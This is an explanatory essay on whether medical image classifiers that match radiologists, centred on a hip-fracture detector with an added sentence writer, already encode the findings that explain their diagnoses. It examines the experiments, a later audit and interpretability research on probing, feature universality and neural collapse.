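# Do classifiers that match expert performance already contain the features needed to explain them?

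## What exactly is claimed?

A medical image classifier is a computer program that diagnoses from a picture, such as an X-ray. Most current ones are neural networks, which engineers fit to large collections of pictures with known diagnoses instead of writing diagnostic rules. Some of these networks now match specialists on set tests, but they output only a score. A radiologist who reports a broken hip also names findings, the visible signs that support the diagnosis. For example, the broken ends of the bone may have slipped apart (a displaced fracture), or the bone may have broken into several fragments (a comminuted fracture).

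In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018) argued that a well-trained network with human-level or better performance at a medical task "will already have learned to identify features to explain its ...", and that engineers can extend it to produce constrained text. Their evidence came from their own hip-fracture detector. They froze its internal settings and trained a second, small network to turn its internal numbers into a sentence about the fracture. Gale, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) presented the work at a biomedical imaging symposium as *Producing radiologist quality reports for interpretable deep learning*. Oakden-Rayner, the group's radiologist, stated the conclusion more bluntly in a blog post, *Explain yourself, machine. Producing simple text descriptions for AI interpretability*, writing that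 the image model had learned to distinguish fine characteristics of fractures "despite never being trained on them".

Gale and colleagues offer their method for any deep-learning image model, but their claim covers only networks that perform at human level. The text follows one fixed sentence pattern with a vocabulary of 26 words. The claim also assumes that most diagnoses from images rest on very few findings (under five for most diseases, by Oakden-Rayner's estimate). The methods section of the 2018 paper presents the central idea more modestly, as a hypothesis that the network learned the features needed to describe a fracture while learning to detect one.

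### From picture to score

An X-ray of a hip may show that the neck of the thigh bone has broken and the ends have slipped apart. A computer receives this image as a grid of brightness values. The grid is 1,024 by 1,024 in the detector described in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017). The detector passes the grid through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in earlier stages. A layer consists of units, and each unit responds to one pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. The strength of the response is the unit's activation. Early units typically respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later units respond to combinations of earlier patterns.

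The hip detector had 172 layers with 12 units each. These layers, called the encoder, turned the picture into a coarse map of 8 by 8 regions with 412 numbers for each region, about 26,000 activations in all. A final step then reduced the activations to a diagnosis.

The network's weights, the adjustable numbers in its arithmetic, determine what each unit responds to. The detector had about 1.4 million of them. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the scores are worthless. Each training step runs a small batch of labelled X-rays through the network (14 at a time here), measures how far the scores fall from the right answers, and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The detector went through 45,492 images 25 times, for a total of about 81,000 adjustments. Our X-ray was labelled "fracture" and, as an additional training signal, the label recorded whether the break lay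 inside or outside the capsule of the hip joint. It did not record displacement. We can therefore use the detector to test the claim for displacement, comminution and impaction (one part of the bone driven into another), but much less cleanly for location, because the engineers had supplied a coarse version of it.

The network's score lies between 0 and 1, but Oakden-Rayner warns against reading it as a probability. The scores only rank X-rays by how likely they are to show a fracture. The usual measure of accuracy, the AUC, depends only on this ranking. It is the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with a fracture above a random one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The detector reached 0.994. Its test set held 348 fractures and about 3,000 hips without one. These form roughly a million pairs of one hip with a fracture and one without, and the network ranked about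 6,000 of those pairs in the wrong order.

"Expert-level" means that a network matches or exceeds specialists on a stated test set and metric, so the meaning of the claim depends heavily on the details of the comparison. In 2017 Gale and colleagues estimated human performance from the original hospital reports rather than by testing radiologists on the images. The estimate was generous, because it treated the reports as if the radiologists had seen only the frontal X-ray. With the threshold set for few false alarms, 97% of the network's fracture calls were right and it caught 92% of the fractures. The estimates for radiologists were 93% and 97% respectively. "Radiologist-level" meant that these differences were not significant. *Automatic Hip Fracture Identification and Functional Subclassification with Deep Learning* (2019) reports "at least expert-level" accuracy for another hip network,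 based on a direct comparison with specialists and senior residents on 100 images.

Both results concern the networks' answers and don't show how the networks reach them. A hip-fracture network can get its accuracy from information other than the bone. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), one such network's AUC fell to 0.52, about chance, on a test set matched for patient traits and the circumstances of imaging.

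### Three claims in one

The sentence from 2018 contains three claims, and each can be true without the next.

- The network encodes the finding. A simple reader, trained for the purpose, can recover "displaced" from the activations. The word "simple" matters, because the X-ray itself shows the displacement, and a powerful enough reader could dig it out of the raw pixels with no help from the detector.
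- The decision uses the finding. If someone changes the encoded displacement and leaves the rest alone, the diagnosis changes.
- A person can use the finding as an explanation. A doctor who hears "displaced" learns something about why the network answered as it did, and can check it against the picture.

Gale and colleagues wanted to show that the network encodes the finding and that its explanations satisfy doctors, and they were fairly open about the gap between the two. They distinguish two meanings of "interpretability". Machine-learning specialists want to understand the mechanism, while doctors want the sort of explanation they get from other doctors. Gale and colleagues concede in the 2018 paper that such explanations often come after the fact and may not reflect how the decision was made. An explanation can therefore be interpretable in the doctors' sense even if the network doesn't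 use the finding at all. But the phrase "to explain its decisions" suggests that the network does use it, and most of the practical value depends on whether that is true.

A network can encode a finding without using it to classify an image. Suppose a network's last layer has just two units. One gives the displacement in millimetres, which is 8 for our X-ray. The other gives the darkness of the fracture line on a scale from 0 to 1, here 0.9. The final step multiplies the displacement by 0 and the darkness by 1, then adds the results to get a score of 0.9, which indicates a fracture. A reader that uses the displacement unit will report the displacement correctly for every patient, and its sentence for this one, "severely displaced fracture", will be true. A doctor would probably be content with that explanation. But changing the 8 to 0 or 80 would leave the score at 0.9.

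The example is adapted from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), where a tiny network adds three numbers. One of its internal values exactly equals the sum of the first two, so a reader trained on that value recovers the sum without error, but the output does not depend on that value. Real networks can show the same gap. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes experiments that erased properties such as part of speech from a language network and measured how its predictions changed. How well a reader could recover a property was a poor guide to whether the predictions depended on it. Researchers who study the insides of networks now largely agree on this point. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using such readers only to generate hypotheses, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the same field, repeats that accurate reading does not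 imply a causal role.

Suppose instead that the score is the sum of two hundred small contributions, each from a different pattern. Many of these patterns overlap, such as a step in the outer edge of the bone, a step in the inner edge, a shortened neck, a leg turned outwards and a certain grain in the bone. Displacement is one of the patterns and supplies 1% of the total. A reader can recover it, and removing it in a borderline case changes the answer from "fracture" to "no fracture", so the network encodes the finding and uses it. Displacement is still nearly worthless as an explanation, because a doctor who hears only "displaced" will take 1% of the reason for the whole reason. The full list would be complete, but a doctor couldn't weigh two hundred overlapping items in the minute available.

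Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) make this more plausible in *DDxBasis*. They built a classifier whose score is an exact sum of contributions from 144 learned patterns, 12 for each of 12 layers. They consider more than a hundred overlapping concepts too many to weigh, so most of their method regroups them into a few contrasts between diagnoses.

### What hangs on it

If the claim is true, adding explanations to a classifier takes little extra work. A radiologist labelled all 4,010 fractures in the hip dataset with seven descriptive terms in under three hours, whereas Oakden-Rayner recalls that the original dataset took six months to produce. Describing a known fracture is easy, even when it is subtle enough that experts would find it hard to spot. Oakden-Rayner expects the same method to work on retinal photographs (labelled for microaneurysms and hard exudates, two signs of diabetic eye disease)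 and lung scans (with nodules labelled as large, spiculated or cavitating), but grants that the evidence is one set of experiments on one dataset.

If the network doesn't encode the findings, a reader can't recover them, and engineers have to redesign the network. One option is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named findings first and computes the diagnosis from them. Training one requires images with the findings marked, which Huang and colleagues note are scarce in medicine. Some of the advertised saving has little to do with the claim, because three hours of labelling produces the same labels whether they are used to train a reader on a frozen network or a bottleneck model from scratch. If the claim is true, engineers would avoid retraining the classifier, which risks making it less accurate, and would not have to test it again.

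The problem is subtler if the network encodes the findings but bases its decision on something else. The engineers' sentences may well describe the X-ray accurately, but explaining the network requires describing what it does rely on. The common fallback is a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a prediction, which shows where the network's evidence is but not what it is.

This bears on safety because doctors, as Oakden-Rayner describes, use the findings in a report to check its conclusion. If a report mentions an irregular mass in the breast and then finds no evidence of cancer, even a reader who isn't an imaging specialist can tell that it contains a mistake. The same check works on a classifier only if the sentence and the diagnosis are based on the same features. In the two-unit network above, they aren't. If the darkness unit had responded to a fold of skin, the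 score would have been wrong, and the sentence about displacement would not have revealed why. How far medicine should rely on explanations at all is disputed. Oakden-Rayner (2022), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, came to count over-reliance on them among the reasons medical AI disappoints in practice, while Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, revisit such criticisms and defend explainable AI.

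### Which networks can test it

Since 2018, people have started looking for findings inside networks trained on quite different kinds of material, and what a success means depends on what the network was trained on.

A label-only classifier learns from images and diagnoses, without findings or report text. The hip detector comes close to this, though it also used coarse location labels, and it had no earlier training on other images. If a simple probe recovers displacement from such a network, the network learned it without a label for it, which is the situation the 2018 claim describes. The 2019 hip network, however, was trained on classes that separate displaced from undisplaced fractures, so finding displacement in it would not be surprising.

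Other encoders learn from images alone. DINOv3, which Huang and colleagues use, was trained on ordinary photographs without any diagnoses. Engineers then freeze it and train a small classifier on top. Its features still carry medical information: a linear classifier on its last layer gets 71% of skin lesions right, averaged over seven classes, and 97% of blood cells, averaged over eight. Finding displacement in such an encoder would help anyone who wants explanations with little extra work, but it wouldn't support the 2018 argument that expert-level training on diagnoses produces the findings. It would weaken that argument somewhat, because the same finding in a label-only classifier might then owe little to the diagnoses either.

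Report-trained models learn from images paired with clinicians' written reports. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the model's developer, describes one such model for radiology. Its encoder learned from about six million pairs of images and reports by matching each image to its true description and rejecting false ones. The developers chose many of the false descriptions to read almost like the true one but differ on a clinical point. This directly trains the encoder to distinguish a displaced fracture from an undisplaced one whenever the reports record the difference. *RadPRISM* (2026) uses a similar sequence, in which reports first shape the encoder and linear readers then identify findings from the frozen encoder's output. Because report-trained models have already been given the findings in words, only classifiers trained on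 labels alone test the original claim.

In the Harrison.ai results, a linear reader recovers "displaced fracture" from the model's activations with an AUC of 0.916 and "comminuted fracture" with 0.951. Mall and colleagues then took cases without the finding, added the reader's direction to the activations or subtracted it, and measured how the score of the corresponding word changed. For comminution, the score rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. For displacement, it fell in both cases. They class displacement as dependable for detection and suppression, but a fall in both cases is also roughly what one would expect if the intervention had merely disturbed the network. An AUC above 0.9 therefore leaves it unclear how the model uses displacement, even though the word was in its training data.

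## What did the hip-fracture study show?

In the 2018 experiment, Gale and colleagues left the finished hip-fracture detector unchanged and trained a second network to write sentences from its activations. They then checked whether the sentences were correct and whether doctors found them satisfying.

### Adding sentences to a finished detector

The dataset held 50,363 X-ray images, each of one hip, and the paper reports 4,010 fractures among them. Gale and colleagues used 41,032 images for training, 4,754 for choosing between versions of the detector, and 4,577 for testing. No patient appeared in more than one set. The fracture counts for the three sets add up to 3,685, not 4,010. A later audit of the detector reports 640 fractures in what appears to be the same test set, where the 2018 paper reports 348.

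The hospital's original reports described the fractures too inconsistently to use for training, so Oakden-Rayner labelled every fracture himself for displacement (subtle, mild, moderate or severe), comminution and impaction. Doctors usually decide how to treat a hip fracture, including whether to operate, based on its displacement and comminution. The labelling took him three hours, or less than three seconds per fracture.

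The group then put the labels into a template. Each sentence describing a fracture gives the degree of displacement, adds "comminuted" or "impacted" where they apply, and gives the fracture's location on the neck of the femur, the short bridge of bone below the ball of the hip joint. Some also mention a torn-off fragment. Every hip without a fracture got the same sentence, which reported no fracture.

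The sentence writer is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of network that produces a sequence one item at a time while keeping a running state. Here it has two layers, each with a state of 512 numbers. Its input is the detector's final 8-by-8 map of activations. For each word, it goes through the same steps:

- It gives each of the 64 regions a weight between 0 and 1, based on the activations and on its state after the previous word. This step is called attention, and it lets the network draw on different parts of the picture for different words.
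- It multiplies each region's activations by that region's weight and passes the result through the two layers.
- It combines the new state, the previous word and the weighted activations into a probability for each of the 26 words in its vocabulary, plus four markers such as "end of sentence".

Training rewards the sentence writer for giving the correct word a high probability. For a sentence of $L$ words, where $p_t$ is the probability it gave to the correct word at position $t$, the error is

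$$\ell = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t$$

A correct word with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Words that occur in every fracture sentence soon add almost nothing, so most of the remaining error comes from words that vary, such as "mildly" or "comminuted". Training changes only the sentence writer's weights. If the sentence writer learns to write "severely displaced" in the right places, information about displacement must have been recoverable from the classifier's activations, even though nobody had trained the classifier on displacement.

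### How good were the sentences?

Gale and colleagues first scored the sentences with BLEU, which measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a generated sentence also occur in a reference sentence. A perfect match scores 100. On the 348 test fractures, the sentence writer scored 77.97. A model of the same design, trained on sentences from the original reports, scored 25.67. They left out the hips without fractures because their stock sentence would have inflated the score.

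The researchers call the result unsurprising, and it is weak evidence that the network gets the clinical findings right, because most of the template never changes. Suppose the correct sentence is "there is a mildly displaced fracture of the subcapital neck of femur", where "subcapital" means just below the ball of the hip joint. A network that writes "severely" instead of "mildly" and "transcervical" (through the middle of the neck) instead of "subcapital" gets both clinical facts wrong and still matches 10 of the 12 words, or 83%. The actual figure for single words was 91.9%, or about one wrong word in twelve.

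Oakden-Rayner then judged the meaning of the sentences for 200 randomly chosen test fractures. The generated sentences described the location appropriately in 90% of cases and the character of the fracture (displacement, comminution and so on) in 98%. For the original reports, the figures were 99% and 78%. When a report fell short on character, it was usually because it didn't mention it, whereas the template always includes a statement about displacement. The 98% therefore doesn't show that the network detected more than the hospital's radiologists did.

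The rating also comes from the person who wrote the labels, and the stock phrasing would have revealed which sentences a machine had written. It is also hard to reconcile with the BLEU score, which should have been near 99% for single words if 90% of the locations and 98% of the characters had matched the labels exactly. "Appropriate" was probably a looser standard than agreement with the labels.

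How strictly the judge marked displacement makes a large difference. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, graded 200 random fractures from the same hospital and found 9 subtle, 61 mild, 56 moderate and 74 severe displacements. If the 2018 sample had a similar mix, a network that always wrote "severely displaced" would be right 37% of the time, so 98% under strict marking would be strong evidence that the activations carry displacement. But if the judge also accepted the neighbouring grade, a network that always wrote "moderately displaced" would pass in 191 cases out of 200. Comminution is harder to get right with a fixed answer, since 75 of the 200 fractures had it and 125 did not. I would guess that the sentence writer recovered a good deal about both, but the 2018 paper gives only one figure for character as a whole,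 so nobody can check displacement, comminution and impaction separately.

Most of the location errors were off by one place along the bone. Some sentences described a subcapital fracture as transcervical. Both places are inside the capsule of the hip joint, so the detector's coarse location labels had never separated them. Other sentences described a transcervical fracture as intertrochanteric, which is further down the bone and outside the capsule. These errors occurred even though the detector's training labels separated fractures inside the capsule from those outside it. Oakden-Rayner points out that humans also find these cases difficult on a frontal X-ray alone.

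For the last test, Gale and colleagues showed five doctors with three to seven years of experience 30 fractures, ten each with mild, moderate and severe displacement. The doctors had to imagine that the diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source, and then rated three kinds of explanation from 1 (completely unsatisfactory) to 10 (perfect). Saliency maps averaged 4.4, sentences 7.0, and the two together 8.8. The individual scores hardly overlapped, ranging from 2 to 6 for the maps, 6 to 8 for the sentences and 8 to 9 for the combination.

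These ratings show that the sentences were plausible (competent readers found them convincing), but not that they were faithful (they reported what produced the decision). A radiologist who knew nothing about the detector could have written the same sentences from the same X-rays, and the doctors would presumably have rated them just as highly. All 30 images showed real fractures, so the doctors had no false alarms to catch. The abstract of the version that Gale and colleagues published in 2019 limits the preference to "the cohort of doctors tested". Oakden-Rayner later argued against relying on current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients.

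### Where did the sentences get their information?

Gale and colleagues attribute the information about displacement to the detector, which was trained without displacement labels. But the sentence-writing model was trained with those labels for nearly 3,000 fractures, so it may have done much of the learning.

It was certainly large enough. Two LSTM layers of this size have about 4 million weights if the attention step first adds the regions together, and over 50 million if the regions go in separately, as the published formula suggests. The whole detector has 1.4 million. A network encodes a finding only if a simple reader can recover it, and this reader may not be simple enough. Oakden-Rayner says the group considered putting an ordinary classification layer on the detector and assembling the sentence from its outputs, but saw no strong theoretical reason to prefer either design. There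 may be no such reason when the goal is to write sentences, but the classification layer would have been a much better test of what the detector had learned, because it can compute so little on its own.

The speed of the labelling supports the same conclusion, because it suggests that displacement is easy to see once someone knows the bone is broken. Networks can learn easy visual tasks from few examples. In 2017 Gale and colleagues trained a network with fewer than 12,000 weights on 5,330 cases, and it recognised metal implants almost perfectly. Displacement is subtler than a metal implant, but if it is nearly as easy to learn, a sentence writer could learn it from almost any reasonable summary of the image, even one that didn't come from an expert-level detector.

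The group could have tested whether training on diagnoses produces the findings by training the same sentence writer on two other networks: an untrained copy of the detector, with its weights still at their random starting values, and a network trained on ordinary photographs. If the untrained copy had produced equally good sentences, the detector's training would have contributed nothing to them. If the photograph network had done so, general-purpose visual features would have been enough, without training on fractures. The result would support the claim that training on diagnoses produces the findings only if both networks had done clearly worse. The group had pre-trained networks, since the 2017 paper reports that the detector beat them by 0.035 in AUC, but that comparison covers only detection.

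The claim is also about human-level performance, but the experiment used one detector at one level of accuracy. To show that the findings emerge as a detector reaches expert performance, someone would have to save copies of it at several stages of training and check whether the sentences improve along with the diagnoses. An early copy with an AUC of 0.85, say, might produce sentences that are just as good.

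None of this would show that the diagnosis uses the findings. Gale and colleagues didn't alter any activations to see whether the diagnosis changed. The sentences could also describe findings that the diagnosis doesn't use, because the sentence writer gets more information. The detector averages each of the 412 features over the 64 regions and computes its diagnostic score from the averages, while the sentence writer uses the map from before the averaging.

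Suppose that one feature responds to the inner edge of the bone, with a strength of 1 in two regions and 0 elsewhere. The two regions lie side by side in an intact hip and a step apart in a displaced fracture. The average is 2/64 in both cases, so the arrangement of the regions cannot affect the diagnosis through this feature, but the sentence writer can detect the step and report it. Other features may respond to the step directly, in which case the diagnosis could depend on it. The experiment doesn't show whether it does.

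### Testing the detector against radiologists

In the 2022 audit of the detector, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had 13 doctors read 400 of the test images, half of them with fractures. In 2017 the group had instead estimated human performance from old reports. The main comparison was with five radiologists who used diagnostic monitors and had a median of ten years' experience. The detector's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. At its preset threshold, the detector caught 95.5% of the fractures and correctly cleared 99.5% of the other hips. None of the doctors did better than 94.5% and 97.5%.

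The size of the detector's lead depends on how the radiologists' tentative answers are scored. The readers could give a firm answer either way, or lean one way and ask for more scans. The main analysis counted only a firm call of a fracture as a detection. That rule makes sense for testing whether the detector could spare patients further scans, which is what the authors wanted to know. When tentative calls of a fracture also counted, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a confidence interval of 0.958 to 1.000 that includes the detector's score. The authors say that this second analysis does not reflect clinical practice. Under either rule, the detector at least matches specialists on these images, which is all that the 2018 claim requires. It is therefore a fair test case, and poor overall accuracy can't explain its odd behaviour elsewhere.

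The audit also broke the results down by fracture type, using a method from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A radiologist lists the clinically important subtypes that the training labels ignore, labels the test images for them and measures performance on each group separately. In the 2019 work, performance differed by up to 20% on such groups even where the overall score looked good. For the hip detector, "subtle" meant little or no step in the hard outer layer of the bone (the cortex), and "severe" meant that the bone had shifted by more than half its width.

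| Fractures in the audit | Radiologists' AUC | Detector's AUC | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle displacement | 0.982 | 0.964 | 9 |
| Mild displacement | 0.969 | 0.998 | 61 |
| Moderate displacement | 0.990 | 1.000 | 56 |
| Severe displacement | 0.946 | 1.000 | 74 |
| Comminuted | 0.971 | 1.000 | 75 |

The detector does better as displacement increases, as one would expect if it used displacement. But a badly displaced fracture also differs from a normal hip in most other ways, so a detector that relied on the fracture line or the outline of the bone would probably show the same trend. The subtle fractures suggest that the detector can't rely on displacement alone, because they have almost none and it still ranks them above a normal hip about 96% of the time. The sentence writer's vocabulary has few words for whatever distinguishes those fractures from a normal hip. That row has only nine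 cases, so its comparison with radiologists means very little.

### Moving the detector to another hospital

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also ran the detector, without retraining, on 81 hip images from Stanford University Medical Center, 40 of them with fractures. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the Adelaide result. But at the preset threshold of 0.62, the detector caught only 75% of the fractures, with no false alarms. To catch more than 95% of the fractures again, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, where the detector correctly cleared 87.8% of the hips without fractures.

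The steady AUC mildly supports the 2018 claim, since a detector that had learned only cues specific to one Adelaide hospital should rank Stanford's patients poorly. The support is limited because 81 images is a small sample and some misleading cues exist in every hospital. Only a test on matched patients, like the one in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, can expose those shared cues.

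The shift in scores is more worrying for anyone who wants to add sentences. The detector still ranked the Stanford hips in nearly the right order, but its scores had shifted a lot. The activations that produced those scores must have shifted too, and the sentence writer was trained on activations from the Adelaide images. A level of activation that meant "moderately displaced" in Adelaide might mean something else at Stanford. The group published no sentences for the Stanford images, so it is unclear whether this happens. In the manuscript included in Oakden-Rayner's thesis, the group says it has no reasonable explanation for the shift.

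### The mistakes a radiologist would not make

At the preset threshold, the detector made ten errors on the 400 images (2.5%). When a radiologist reviewed the errors, hips with abnormal bone stood out. A targeted search found six such cases among the 400 images. Each had either an unusual internal bone texture from Paget's disease (a disorder of bone renewal) or a badly deformed femoral head. The detector got three of the six wrong.

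Three errors out of six is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%, and the radiologist defined the group only after seeing the errors, which tends to exaggerate the problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues present the audit as a search for possible dangers and did not run significance tests on the subgroups. If the pattern is real, it suggests that the detector relies partly on what normal bone looks like. Displacement produces a step in the cortex whether or not the patient has Paget's disease, so a detector that depended mainly on displacement should cope with abnormal bone fairly well. The labels did not record bone disease, so a routine breakdown by age or sex would not have found the group. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically relevant failures still don't always match the patient information that developers have.

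The authors were also surprised that the detector missed a clearly displaced fracture, which a radiologist would consider easy. This is the most direct evidence in either study against the idea that the detector uses displacement as a doctor would. However, it is a single case, and the AUC in the table above weakens the evidence slightly. The AUC for moderate and severe displacement was 1.000 after rounding, so the missed fracture probably scored higher than nearly all the normal hips, even though its score was not above 0.62.

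The researchers looked for a reason in heat maps made with a method called Grad-CAM. Across the test images, the maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the femoral neck, which forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve from the thigh bone to the pelvis that radiologists check for breaks. The maps rarely highlighted the outer edge, even when the fracture had plainly broken it and the detector had given the right answer. In the missed case, the outer edge was also broken, but the displaced pieces lined up so that Shenton's line still looked plausible. This false curve may have led the detector to classify the hip as intact.

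If that is right, the detector learned a sign that radiologists use, even though nobody labelled it. This favours the 2018 claim. But the sentence template has no term for Shenton's line, and a detector that checks one edge of the bone does not measure displacement as a whole. The phrase "severely displaced fracture" would then describe the X-ray correctly but mislead readers about what the detector had picked up.

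The authors add that they can conclude little from one error and that heat maps have known failings. Resolution may be another problem. If the maps came from the detector's last layer, as Grad-CAM maps usually do, each cell covers 128 by 128 pixels, which is coarse for distinguishing the two edges of the femoral neck.

The audit reports scores and heat maps for the missed fracture but no sentence from the sentence writer, although this would have been an ideal case for it. The words "severely displaced" next to a score below the threshold would have given the group an example of a finding that the detector encoded but didn't weight enough, and given a doctor a reason to look again. A sentence saying there was no fracture would have repeated the detector's mistake in more convincing language.

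## Why would training on diagnoses alone produce the findings clinicians cite?

The hip detector was trained without labels for displacement, yet the sentence writer could describe displacement from the detector's activations. That could be an accident of one experiment. The 2018 claim is general, so supporting it requires explaining why training on diagnoses should lead a network to learn the findings.

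### What the labels demand

Suppose that a group of X-rays look alike in every respect that matters, and that 80% of them come from patients with a fracture. If a network gives them all the score $p$, its average error on the group, under the usual training measure, is

$$-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest when $p = 0.8$, and the same reasoning works for any other percentage. An ideal network's score for each image would therefore equal the chance of disease given everything visible in it, though real networks only approximate this.

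Suppose the visible evidence of a fracture consists of findings, such as a dark line through the bone or a step in its outer edge. The ideal score is then some function of the findings, and the network has to compute that score from the pixels. A badly broken hip differs from a normal one in many ways, so a crude cue is enough to identify it. Crude cues are less useful in hard cases, where a faint dark line may be a fracture or a fold of skin. A network that reliably gets both right must contain something that responds differently to the two. Whatever its form, it carries the same evidence as the finding. If experts need findings to settle hard cases, a network that matches them on those cases should have an equivalent.

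Gale and colleagues also expect that the labels for building a classifier will often overlap with the labels for explaining it. This overlap makes explanations easier to produce, but it doesn't help show that training on diagnoses alone produces the findings clinicians cite, because the engineers supplied the overlapping findings and the network didn't have to discover them.

The best-documented parallel is InceptionV1, a network trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet to name the main object in each. The classes include about a hundred kinds of dog, but the labels don't identify the dogs' parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) showed that the network nevertheless has units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, which it combines into units for dog heads. It detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately over three layers before combining them into units that respond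 to both, although a unit that responded to any jumble of eyes and fur would have been simpler. The researchers traced these steps through the network's weights, which is stronger evidence than a unit's tendency to be active when a dog is present.

InceptionV1's snout detectors are encouraging, because a snout helps identify a breed roughly as a finding helps identify a diagnosis. But the network also contains units that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which seem to help it find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background. The researchers hadn't anticipated these units. Training favours any feature that helps with the task, including features that have no name.

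Other units respond to unrelated things, such as one that is active for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues also found that the network forms a detector specific to cars, then spreads the car feature in the next layer over units that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition and believe it lets the network use fewer units. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. A classifier with no single unit for displacement may therefore still encode it as a pattern across many units. But displacement and comminution often occur in the same hip, so they would be harder to tell apart if they were stored in the same units.

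### Do separate networks learn the same features?

If all good networks learned the same features, experts might have learned them too. Olah and colleagues use the term "universality hypothesis" for the idea that similar features form across networks and tasks. They found curve detectors in four well-known networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), and saw a couple of such simple features recur in networks trained on photographs of places. They call this evidence "anecdotal" and warn that two units can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing, as a unit for fur texture and one for a dog's body would be. The findings in a radiology report are much closer in complexity to a dog's body than to a curve, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of feature the 2018 claim depends on.

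Huh and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks trained on different data, even pictures and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. Their evidence is that different networks increasingly represent the same items in similar ways, and that the similarity tends to grow with capability. They attribute the trend to larger models and to more varied data and tasks. The hip detector had 1.4 million weights, data from one hospital and essentially one task, so by that reasoning it should be among the last networks to converge. The large report-trained models are better candidates.

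Researchers still disagree about how much networks converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites a technical challenge by Gröger and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), and concludes that some of the apparent similarity may come from chance correlations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after calibration, networks are still similar in how they relate items to one another, but that the similarity weakens substantially when distances are compared more strictly.

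Even the favourable results don't show that networks learn the findings clinicians cite. Two networks can both represent one X-ray as more similar to a second than to a third, even if neither has a direction that represents displacement. The similarities they share can also differ from those doctors see.

Chris Olah conjectures that how easily people can understand a model depends partly on how close it is to human level. Evan Hubinger paraphrased the conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), and Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate. In this account, very simple models, such as a linear formula, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger networks are messier because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. As networks improve, their concepts become crisper until they reach about human level. Beyond that, the concepts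 stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

If this is right, expert-level classifiers are close to the best place to look for findings. But the main observation supporting it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* is that better image networks have clearer concepts. InceptionV1, for example, is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post in its comments, did not think this was strong evidence. He argued that it is hard to be confident a network's concept is the human one without knowing how the network constructs it. He added that concepts can be easy to understand but still hard to recover, as neuroscientists find with human brains.

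"Human level" is also ambiguous here. A small network can match experts on one narrow test without understanding anatomy nearly as well as they do, so its accuracy is a poor guide to its place on Olah's curve. Unfamiliar features may also appear earlier than the curve suggests. Olah remarked in the same discussion that through ordinary image networks he had learned more than he ever needed to know about telling dog breeds apart. A person can learn such features with effort, but in a hip detector they would be missing from the radiologist's usual vocabulary and from a template of 26 words.

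### Two findings, one score

The argument from hard cases shows that the network must extract the evidence, but not that it keeps the pieces of evidence separate.

Suppose one mammogram shows a spiculated mass (a lump with spikes radiating from its edge), another shows a suspicious calcification (a cluster of tiny calcium specks), and each finding on its own means an 80% chance of cancer. A perfect classifier gives both images a score of 0.8, and nobody can tell from the score which finding was present. If the last layer had a single unit for "mass or calcification", the classifier would be just as accurate.

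The two findings look so different that the network's first layers must respond to them differently. Any later layer can merge those responses, so a reader can identify which finding was present only from the layers before the merge.

If a mass and a calcification together mean a 95% chance of cancer, the network has to distinguish one finding from two, but it still doesn't have to record which one it found. It does have to record this when context affects the two findings differently. For example, scar tissue from an old operation can look like a spiculated mass. Suppose that surgical clips in the picture lower the chance of cancer to 40% for a mass but leave it at 80% for a calcification. The network then has to keep the two findings apart until it has taken the clips into account, after which it can merge them. In general, a network needs to separate two findings only for as long as the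 diagnosis depends on them in different ways.

Training can push the merger much further. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied networks that were trained further after they already classified every training image correctly. They found that the last layer's activations for images of the same class draw together until they nearly coincide with the class average, and named this neural collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that in neural collapse the class averages also move as far apart as possible, in a symmetrical arrangement, and the final step's weights line up with them. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle.

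In a fully collapsed cancer classifier, a cancer that appears as a mass and one that appears as a calcification have the same last-layer activations, so a probe on that layer would do no better than chance at telling them apart. The same would be true of mild and severe displacement in a fully collapsed fracture detector.

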